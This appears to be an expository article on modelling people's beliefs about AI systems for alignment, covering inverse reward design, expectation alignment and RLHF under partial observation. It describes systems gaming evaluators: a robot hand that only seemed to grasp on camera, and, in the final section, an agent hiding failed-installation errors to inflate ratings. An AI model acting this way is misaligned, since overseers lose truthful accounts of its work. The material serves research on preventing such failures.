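# Theory of mind in human-AI interaction: modelling what people believe about an AI system in order to align it

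## Theory of mind and why people's beliefs about an AI matter

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict the agent's behaviour from them. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Roboticists took it up later, and *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces the first systematic attempt to a 2002 paper by Scassellati on a humanoid robot. Theory of mind matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because people's instructions, demonstrations and ratings depend on what they believe about the system. Some of those beliefs are false, so a system that takes people's words or ratings at face value can learn the wrong thing from sincere feedback.

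### The robot hand

An early case is OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a June 2017 post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray that described a way to train simulated robots without writing down a goal. A person watches two short video clips of the robot and picks the one closer to what they want. Software learns a scoring rule from those picks, the robot practises until it scores well, and the person gets new clips to compare. This worked well on some tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 picks, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

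In a grasping task, a robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be holding the object on video, but evaluators approved.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat the episode as a case of false belief. In their account, the evaluators liked seeing the robot grip a ball, sometimes believed that the video showed this, and gave feedback accordingly. If the learner attributes their praise to what the hand really did, it learns that hovering between the camera and the ball is good, and further rounds of the same feedback reinforce this. If the learner instead takes into account that the evaluator believed the hand had closed on the ball, the same praise becomes evidence that grasping is good. The learner can then start practising the grasp, even if it has never managed one.

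The second learner does better only if it has the belief right, which Lang and Forré assume for the sake of the example. (A section below covers their formal model of an evaluator's beliefs.) OpenAI's researchers instead drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which corrected the evaluators' belief and removed the need to model it. This is an easy fix once somebody has noticed the mistake and a few lines on a screen can correct it. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a long computer program. Lang and Forré point to 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people who were short of time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and code.

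### Beliefs about beliefs

The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, though they granted that this experiment alone could not rule out simpler explanations, such as her familiarity with similar situations.

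False beliefs are a stricter test of theory of mind, because when an agent's beliefs are true, an observer can predict its behaviour from the facts and ignore its mind. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) gives a typical story. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. A child who is asked where Murat will look when he comes back should say the drawer, because Murat thinks the chocolate is still there. Answering correctly requires first-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else thinks of the world. Children begin to manage this at around four. Most three-year-olds name the toy box, where the chocolate really is.

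In a second version of the story, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but Ayla does not notice him. Ayla still thinks Murat will look in the drawer, although he would now go straight to the toy box. Working this out takes second-order theory of mind, which is reasoning about what one person thinks about another person's mind, and children need another one to three years to develop it. When Arslan and colleagues tried a version of the task on 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% of the answers were right. In 65% of the wrong answers, the children reported what Murat believed instead of what Ayla believed about him. Adults can follow more levels, but Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four such embeddings are enough to make people uncomfortable.

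Murat can do this reasoning too. He knows that Ayla expects him at the drawer, and he can use this to surprise her or correct her. An AI system dealing with a person is in Murat's position, because the person has beliefs about the system's own mind or behaviour. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) gives a mild example in which an AI helper that explains a technical term may have reason to estimate how far the reader believes the explanation is correct.

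For an AI system, second-order theory of mind is a model of what a person believes about the system's mind or behaviour. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) defines it as a robot's belief about a human's model of the robot, but classes a child's belief about whether a robot is listening as first-order because it concerns a plain fact. By that classification, the evaluators' mistake about the hand would probably also be first-order. The wider usage is more convenient for alignment because a false belief about a plain fact can spoil feedback as much as a false belief about a goal.

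### What people want and what they expect

Much research has modelled what a person wants but not what the person thinks of the machine. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett et al., 2024) illustrates the gap with an autonomous car on a highway and a human driver beside it. The car can try to work out whether the driver is aggressive or defensive and whether she wants to merge into its lane, but what she does also depends on what she expects the car to do. If she wants to merge and thinks the car is accelerating to pass her, she may wait and merge behind it. If she thinks it is hanging back, she may merge in front. The car knows its own policy but not how the driver predicts it will behave, and the driver doesn't know the policy.

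Brooks and Szafir give a similar example, in which people walk past a robotic arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone confident that the arm will stay near the box passes close by, while someone who suspects that it may move to a new task keeps further away. Both are going to the same place, but an observer who modelled only their wants might wrongly conclude that the second person prefers a longer walk.

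The human's model of the AI is everything a person believes about the system, and its content can be wrong in four ways that matter here. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A household version of this example can illustrate all four errors. In it, the owner wants the robot to reach the door while staying off the rug.

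A person who wants a robot to keep off her rug may be mistaken about what it can do. If she believes its wheels are too small to climb the edge of the rug, she says "go to the door" without mentioning the rug, and the robot drives straight across. She may also be mistaken about what it has done. She comes home, finds it at the door and praises it because she hasn't noticed the tracks on the rug. She may be mistaken about what it has learned. After steering it around the rug twice, she assumes it has learned to avoid the rug and stops correcting it, and the robot takes her silence for approval. Finally, she may be mistaken about what it is aiming at or about to do. When the robot turns towards the rug to get past a chair, she thinks it is going to cross and hits the off switch.

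Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it carry out its planned trajectory and making it stop where it is. If its owner switches it off, the robot should infer that its plan was worse than stopping. This inference is sound if the owner knew the plan. In the chair example, she rejected a plan that the robot never had, so the robot lowers its estimate of a route that she would have liked.

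### The formal vocabulary

Researchers usually model such situations as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (where the robot is), actions (the moves it can make), transition probabilities (how likely each move is to lead to each next state, since a wheel may slip) and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions.

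The reward function scores single steps. Say that every step costs the owner 1 point, a step on the rug costs her 2 more, and arrival at the door is worth 10. The return scores the whole trajectory, in the simplest case by adding up its rewards. Straight across takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and returns 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. The way round takes six steps and returns 10 − 6 = 4. (The return need not be a sum of this kind. Lang and Forré leave room for people who value a trajectory for something that no single step contains.)

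In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards are given and the machine searches for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a person's behaviour and an assumption about how the person chooses. If the owner steers the robot round the rug and always picks the best route, her reward function must penalise a step on the rug by at least 1 point more than a step elsewhere, because the detour is two steps longer but avoids two steps on the rug. A single demonstration isn't enough to determine how far above 1 the extra penalty is.

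Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements of the system's behaviour, then trains the policy on that model. The robot hand was trained this way, and developers have since used the method on language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. An assistance game treats the robot and its owner as players in a cooperative game. Both are scored by the owner's reward function, but only she knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch her or ask her before it commits to a route.

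All of these need some account of how people choose, and people do not always choose the best option. The standard allowance for this is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The probability that a person picks option a grows exponentially with its value, and dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If going round the rug has value 4, the other route has value 2, and β is 1, then exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(2) about 7.4, so the owner goes round the rug with probability 54.6 / 62.0, or 88%. With β at 0 the probability would be 50%, and with β at 3 it would be more than 99%.

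Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. This assumption yields the Boltzmann distribution, with a wider margin giving a lower β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that in practice researchers treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Whether human error follows this distribution at all is disputed.

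With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, and RLHF adopted it in that form. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to pairs of clips one to two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because raters occasionally make mistakes however obvious the better clip is. Neither the model nor this allowance for error helps with the robot hand. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, whereas a misleading camera angle biases every evaluator in the same direction. The formula also uses the reward of the clip as recorded and has no term for what the rater thought the clip showed.

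The rug example shows what such a term would do. Suppose a learner, again with β at 1, starts with even odds that the owner minds the rug, at 2 points a step, or does not mind it at all. An owner who minds steers the robot round it with probability 88%. For an owner who does not mind, going straight across is worth 6 points, and she steers the robot round with probability 12%. If the learner sees her steer the robot round once, the probability it assigns to her minding the rug rises from 50% to 88%.

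A third hypothesis is that the owner does not care about the rug but wrongly believes that the robot gets stuck at its far edge half the time. Going straight across is then worth 1 point to her (half of the 10 points, minus 4 for the steps), and she goes round with probability 95%. Starting from equal odds on all three hypotheses, one detour leaves 45% for the owner who minds the rug, 49% for the owner who expects the robot to get stuck, and 6% for the owner with neither motive. More detours would nearly rule out the owner with neither motive but would separate the other two only very slowly. A learner without the third hypothesis would grow steadily more certain that this owner minds the rug, and would keep taking the long way round even though she does not care.

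## Beliefs about what the AI can do, and objectives that misfire

An owner who thinks her robot's wheels are too small to cross the rug doesn't tell it to avoid the rug, and the robot drives across it. Her instruction would have worked if she had been right about the wheels. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formalizes this kind of failure. In its account, a person starts with outcomes she wants, predicts how the robot would behave under various reward functions, and writes down one she expects to produce those outcomes. If her beliefs about the robot are wrong, the reward function can misfire even though she reasoned correctly from them.

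### Two models and a set of expectations

In this framework, a domain is a Markov decision process without its reward function. It also specifies a starting state and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot's domain describes what the robot can do, and the human's domain describes what the person believes it can do. For simplicity, both have the same states and starting state, but they can differ in which actions exist and what those actions lead to. In the rug example, the robot's domain contains a move onto the rug and the owner's does not.

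An expectation set represents what the person wants. Each expectation limits how often the robot visits certain states, measured by occupancy frequency, which counts visits but gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a visit at step two counts as 0.81. "Stay off the rug" becomes a frequency of exactly 0 for the rug squares, and "get to the door" becomes a frequency above 0 for the door. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that people's wishes about where the robot goes can be translated into these numbers, not that people think in them.

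A person could hand over the expectation set instead of a reward function, but the set may be very long, while a reward function takes a few lines of code. People also leave out whatever they think cannot happen. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't jump won't tell it to stay off the table.

The last part is a planning function, which takes a domain and a reward function and returns the policies the person thinks the robot might choose. This makes it possible to describe someone who knows exactly what the robot can do but fails to foresee a shortcut.

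A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose meets all her expectations in her own domain. Such a reward function is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for it in the robot's domain breaks one of those expectations. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all of them in the robot's domain. The robot must find such a policy or recognise that none exists, and it uses the reward function only as evidence of what the person expected.

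### The two switches

Suppose a robot can press a left switch, which takes it to a safe state, or a right switch, which takes it to an unsafe one. Once in either state, it can do nothing more. Its supervisor wants it to reach the safe state, but she believes the right switch leads there and the left switch leads to the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the human and correct for the robot. Their reward functions assign points to each action in each state. Since the robot acts only once, a reward function here consists of two numbers, L points for pressing the left switch and R points for pressing the right one.

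If L is greater than R, the supervisor expects the robot to press the left switch, which she believes is the unsafe one, so she rejects the reward function. She can therefore accept only reward functions in which R is at least as large as L. With any of these, pressing the right switch is an optimal policy for the real robot, and it leads to the unsafe state. If L and R are equal, pressing left is also optimal, but one bad optimal policy is enough to make a reward function misspecified. So every reward function she would accept is misspecified.

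The robot could reach the safe state all along. Her expectations also make sense in both domains, since "end up safe" means the same thing however the switches are wired. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore want the robot to infer her expectations rather than look for one "true" reward function behind the one she wrote.

### Inverse reward design and the search for a true reward

The best-known method that does look for one is in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter only grass and dirt. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, and her reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

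Inverse reward design treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she really has, and it reads this evidence in the world she had in mind when she wrote it. The assumption about Alice is a version of Boltzmann rationality:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's world)

The world Alice had in mind had no lava. A true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, so both explain her choice equally well, and the robot remains unsure whether lava is penalised. It then plans for the worst of the reward functions it still considers plausible, and goes around the lava.

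Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Their robot ended up in the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise grass, dirt and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference problem, because it had to find a reward that was linear in the raw measurements and matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. A robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also miss unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

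A single reward function can work in both domains of the two-switch example, although Mechergui and Sreedharan say that there is none and that the example therefore rules out methods of this type. Suppose the supervisor's reward function gives 1 point for being in the safe state and nothing for either switch. She expects the robot to press the right switch and end up safe, so she accepts it. The real robot presses the left switch and also ends up safe. The reward function works in both cases because it does not depend on the switches.

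The proof excludes this reward function only because points attach to actions and the robot can take no actions in the end states. That restriction is hard to maintain because the framework calculates how often the robot visits a state by adding up the actions it takes there. A state without actions would always have a frequency of zero, so the robot could never meet the expectation of reaching safety. If the end states get a dummy action such as "stay", the supervisor can attach her point to staying in the safe one. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards only to states.

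The theorem is still true, but it needs a different example. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with one door to the study and one to the kitchen, and its owner wants it to visit both rooms. A one-way flap joins the two rooms, and the robot always goes through the flap when it can. The owner believes the flap opens from the study into the kitchen, but it opens from the kitchen into the study. Each step in the study earns p points, and each step in the kitchen earns q points.

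In the owner's domain, the robot must start in the study to see both rooms. Compared with going straight to the kitchen and staying there, this replaces one step in the kitchen with one in the study, so it is optimal only if p is at least q. In the robot's domain, it must start in the kitchen, and by the same reasoning every optimal policy starts there only if q is greater than p. No choice of p and q satisfies both conditions, and adding points for picking either door creates the same conflict.

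A return that scores the whole trajectory, giving 10 points for having been in both rooms, still works in both domains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score trajectories by weighted features, so their method can represent this return if someone includes the right feature.

Inverse reward design can also account for the supervisor's mistake, because it interprets the written reward in the designer's world, and the formula doesn't require that world to be real. Suppose she could reward either the right switch or the left one, and she chose the right. The robot starts with even odds on whether she wants the safe or the unsafe state, the state she wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 1. In her world the right switch leads to safety, so someone who wants safety would choose this reward with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%, and the robot becomes 73% confident that she wants the safe state.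 If it interpreted the same reward in its own domain, where the right switch leads to the unsafe state, it would become 73% confident that she wants the unsafe one.

So the objection succeeds against methods that look for a reward function tied to particular actions, or that interpret the person's reward in the wrong world. It does not apply to a reward defined over outcomes and kept separate from beliefs about how to reach them, but people rarely provide such a reward.

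*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains why a reward function learned from people's choices tends to mix up what they want with what they believe will get them there. People choose partly by what they think will follow. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but believe they are good for her health. Marklund and colleagues prove the result for a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons. If a person compares single steps by where she expects them to lead, but the learner assumes she is judging only the steps themselves, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals her estimate of each state's future value, up to a constant. A rater who has the switches mixed up would prefer clips in which the robot approaches the wrong switch, and the learner would conclude that approaching it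 is good in itself.

Rewarding a state even slightly for what it leads to can be harmful. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent must pass through a slightly unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a very good one, worth a large amount M. It must then wait in a neutral state before it can try again. If the learned reward credits the unpleasant state with just M/20 because it leads somewhere good, and the wait is long enough, the agent maximises its learned reward by staying in the unpleasant state forever. The person then gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. The example is built to be sensitive, and Marklund and colleagues leave a theorem for realistic environments to future work.

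This is a better argument than the two-switch proof for modelling the person's beliefs. A reward function that comes from a person is likely to contain her beliefs about how to achieve her goals, and a robot can't remove those beliefs without knowing what they are.

### Working back from the reward to the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan also give an algorithm for a simple kind of expectation set, which contains only forbidden states (frequency 0) and goal states (frequency above 0). It assumes that the robot knows the human's domain and that the human expects the robot to choose an optimal policy. (An appendix extends it to people who choose noisily.)

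The algorithm infers the goal states and forbidden states from the behaviour that the person must have expected. High and low rewards don't reliably identify these states, because people also use rewards to steer the robot along a route they have in mind, and they give no points to things they regard as certain or impossible. Since the person accepted the reward function, every policy that is optimal for it in her domain must meet her expectations, which means it reaches all the goals and avoids all the forbidden states. The candidates for goals are therefore the states that every optimal policy visits, and the candidates for forbidden states are those that no optimal policy visits.

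Linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints, can compute both lists. The variables are the occupancy frequencies x(s, a), one for each state and action, and the constraints make sure that some policy could produce them:

total frequency of s = (1 if s is the start, otherwise 0) + γ × frequency flowing into s from other states and actions

A further constraint fixes the return at the highest value achievable in the human's domain, so only optimal policies remain. To test whether a state might be forbidden, the program adds a bonus for visiting it. If the best solution still never visits it, the state goes on the list of candidates to avoid. To test whether a state might be a goal, another program looks for an optimal policy that never visits it. If none exists, the state goes on the list of candidates to visit.

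The robot then turns to its own domain and looks for a policy that avoids everything on one list and visits everything on the other. This may be impossible, so each candidate state gets a slack variable d, which cannot be negative and measures how far the policy falls short on that state. The program minimises the sum of the slacks subject to

x(s) − d = 0 for each state it may have to avoid

x(s) + d > 0 for each state it may have to visit

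The second constraint is printed with ≥ instead of >. Since neither x nor d can be negative, the printed constraint would always hold, and the program could leave every goal unmet without registering a conflict. The constraint for goals the user has confirmed has the same error and should require x(s) > 0. Linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, so in practice the right-hand side would have to be a small positive number.

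If all the slacks are zero, the robot has a policy that meets every expectation the person could have had. Otherwise, it asks about the states with positive slack, using questions such as "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" If the person says yes, the requirement becomes binding. If they say no, the state is removed from the list. The robot then solves the program again, and repeats this until it finds a policy, shows that none exists or has no questions left. At worst, it asks about every state.

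In the rug example, suppose the owner has written a reward function that gives −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the door. She thinks the robot cannot get onto the rug, so she expects it to take the six-step route around it. A robot that took the reward function literally would go straight across the rug in four steps. The algorithm lists the door and the squares along the expected route as squares to visit, and all other squares, including those on the rug, as squares to avoid. The robot can satisfy both lists, so it goes around the rug without asking anything.

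Going round the rug is right if she minds the robot crossing it, and wastes two steps if she doesn't. With this algorithm, the robot copies the behaviour that the person imagined wherever it can and asks questions only where it can't, for instance when a chair blocks the way round. It will therefore often leave unused any abilities that its owner doesn't know about. The guarantee is also limited, because a policy with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the door would still satisfy a requirement that the frequency be above 0.

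### Tests on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random layouts per size. In every case the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and the simulated human had a wrong belief about the grid. The averages for the largest grid of each kind were as follows.

| Grid world | What the simulated human gets wrong | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations violated by the baseline |
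|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | Does not know about a movable walkway | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | Is wrong about the obstacles | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | Thinks that certain doors are closed to the robot | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | Is wrong about where the types of terrain are | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | Is wrong about which paths are open | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares, but many to ask a person who wants a robot to cross a room. Problems in the slowest set took under four minutes each on average. Minimax-regret querying, an older method, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

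The last column comes from a simplified version of inverse reward design that omits the method's central step, inferring a probability distribution over true rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan gave it their own two lists of candidate states, assigned a high reward to every state on one and a negative reward to every state on the other, and let it plan. It could not ask questions, whereas their algorithm could ask as many as it needed and got correct answers from the simulation. The comparison shows that treating all the candidates as real goals and prohibitions works badly, but it gives little evidence of how the 2017 method would have performed.

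The algorithm's own violations are not reported because it cannot commit any if it has the right domain for the human, she expects optimal behaviour and her answers are correct. All three conditions held in the experiments. Outside a simulation, someone would have to learn the human's domain, for example from her behaviour, and a mistake there could remove a real prohibition from the list before the robot had asked about it.

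### Goals, plans and unstated subgoals

The idea was first developed for goals rather than rewards. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The quickest way to make it is with the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user had good tea in mind. They call a stated goal misaligned if the robot could achieve it without achieving everything the user wants.

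In this version the user also supplies a plan, in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes down the good leaves and makes the tea. She does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot can still simulate the plan in her model to find the final state she expected, in which there is tea, the tea is good and the robot has used the ladder. What she wants must be part of that state, but the robot cannot reproduce all of it, so it has to find out which parts matter.

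The length of the user's plan is also a clue to this, because the plan would have been shorter if she had wanted just any tea. The robot therefore considers each fact about the final state and, again using a Boltzmann formula, gives it a higher probability of being a goal if wanting it would explain the plan's length. Having good leaves and having used the ladder both get a high probability. The robot asks whether she cares about the ladder, hears that she doesn't, and looks for another way to get the good leaves.

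Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask specific questions because a general one ("is that all you want?") would fail. No user would think to mention that the tea should contain water, though any user could confirm it when asked. Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems in five domains, with simulated users who overestimated what the robot could do. In 13 problems, the robot found a plan that covered everything the user could have wanted and asked no questions. In Blocksworld, where robots stack blocks, the method saved few questions, and in one problem the robot asked an average of 7.3 out of a possible 8. As in the later paper, the robot knew the user's beliefs from the start.

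Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax this assumption. Their robot has a set of possible human models and does not know which one is right. They focus on what people leave unsaid because it seems unavoidable. For example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to the art museum and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre on the way. She may have been looking forward to both but saw no need to mention them, and the metro would skip them.

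The formal counterpart is a bottleneck, a state that every possible route to the goal passes through. The robot collects the bottlenecks of all the human models it considers possible and checks which ones it can visit on a single trip. If it cannot visit them all, it asks the user about some of them, in an order that minimises the expected number of questions. It starts with any bottleneck it cannot reach at all, because it must ask about those anyway, and if the user says one is required, no acceptable route exists.

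On most of the 8 × 8 grids this took about 3 questions on average, compared with about 12 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. On 4 × 4 grids it took 22% to 41% fewer questions. Allowing for several models makes the method more realistic, but the true model still has to be among them. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials for each setting and had not yet tested the method on people, though they named user studies as the next step.

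### Language models and requests that rest on false beliefs

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) apply goal alignment to language models. In their example, a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, and the user incurs overdraft fees.

The experiments used 500 generated planning problems in which the human believed a few false things about the starting situation and the robot knew only some of her goals. Each language model received the human's and the robot's versions of the problem, along with the human's plan, and had to name all her goals. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, named exactly the right goals in 52% of the problems about planetary rovers but only 12% of those about satellites. None of the models asked a question unprompted,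 but this is weak evidence of how they usually behave, because the prompt told them to name the goals in a single answer.

When Sikes and Sreedharan prompted the models to ask questions first, the results improved greatly in some domains. The models got their answers from another language model that knew the true goals, which is easier to learn from than a person who has never put those goals into words. The tested models were fairly small, open-weight ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of 2026 would perform.

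Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, used larger models on a related problem, in which the user is wrong about the task rather than the AI. For example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error. In an exploratory study of real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for what the users were trying to achieve. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

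The benchmark contains 390 such scenarios, written with the help of one language model and scored by another. The first prompt asked each model for a solution without mentioning the user's beliefs. The second told it to work out what the user believed and use this in its solution. The second prompt raised the average solution score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 13 points and that of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B by nearly 12. Both models could evidently infer more about the user's beliefs than they used when simply asked for help.

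## Beliefs about what the AI has done, and feedback on partly seen behaviour

The owner who praises her robot without noticing the tracks on the rug is wrong only about what it has done. People who rate AI systems often miss part of the behaviour too. A user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages the chatbot consulted, and few people read every line of a coding agent's log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what a system learns from RLHF when its evaluators see only part of what it does.

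### Belief as a distribution over trajectories

In their model, the AI system sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only an observation of each state, and different states can look the same to her. From these observations she forms a belief, a probability distribution over the trajectories that might have taken place. She rates what she saw by its expected return, weighting the return of each trajectory by how likely she thinks it is. When she compares two clips, her choice follows the Boltzmann formula, with expected returns in place of true ones.

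Suppose the robot can go round the rug (return 4), cross it with dirty wheels (return 2) or cross it with clean wheels (also 2). Its owner finds it at the door and sees either tracks or no tracks. Her beliefs then fit in a small table:

| What she sees | Went round | Crossed with dirty wheels | Crossed with clean wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No tracks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

This table is the belief matrix B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives her ratings, which are 2 for tracks and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 for no tracks.

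Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Her choices reveal the differences between her ratings, and the learner takes these for differences between the trajectories themselves. It therefore scores crossing with clean wheels at 3.6, the same as going round. Lang and colleagues call this learned score the observation return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is the actual trajectory, o is what the evaluator saw of it, G is the true return, and the sum is over every trajectory s′ she considers possible. If a given trajectory always looks the same to her, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns exactly this score, up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average observation return, instead of J, its average true return. It therefore gives the owner's robot no incentive to go round the rug rather than cross it without leaving tracks.

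### Hidden errors and needless proof

In the rug example, the good and bad behaviour get equal feedback, but in the main example from Lang and colleagues, the bad behaviour gets better feedback. An agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It earns 10 points if the CUDA installation works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure hidden this way loses 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes not being told. The evaluator sees only the log, where a successful installation always appears. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped after installing them or hid a failure.

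Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. Stopping returns 1 and a hidden failure returns 1 − 6 = −5, so she rates this log at the average, −2. She rates a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the actual return by 1 point but raises her rating by 2.

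The table gives each policy's average true return and the average return it appears to have. The first set of results uses these numbers. In the second, the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent | True (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
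| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and log any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. If success is unlikely, the agent should stop. But stopping looks terrible to a suspicious evaluator, so RLHF selects a policy that attempts the installation anyway and logs everything to show that it hid nothing.

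Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. To define them, they measure how far the evaluator is off. The overestimation error of a trajectory is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors. Compared with a reference policy, normally one that is truly optimal,

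- a policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher;
- a policy exhibits overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is lower.

Hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The needless installation cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. It may seem odd to count better information as a failure, but information can cost more than it is worth, as when a PhD student spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next step. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. (A later section compares definitions of deception.)

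The theorem that links these definitions to RLHF also assumes that each trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator. It compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and it states that the former must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

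The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs (the expected return as evaluators judge it from what they observe) and a lower J (the true expected return) than the truly optimal policy, so the gap between J_obs and J is larger for it. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must lead evaluators to overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

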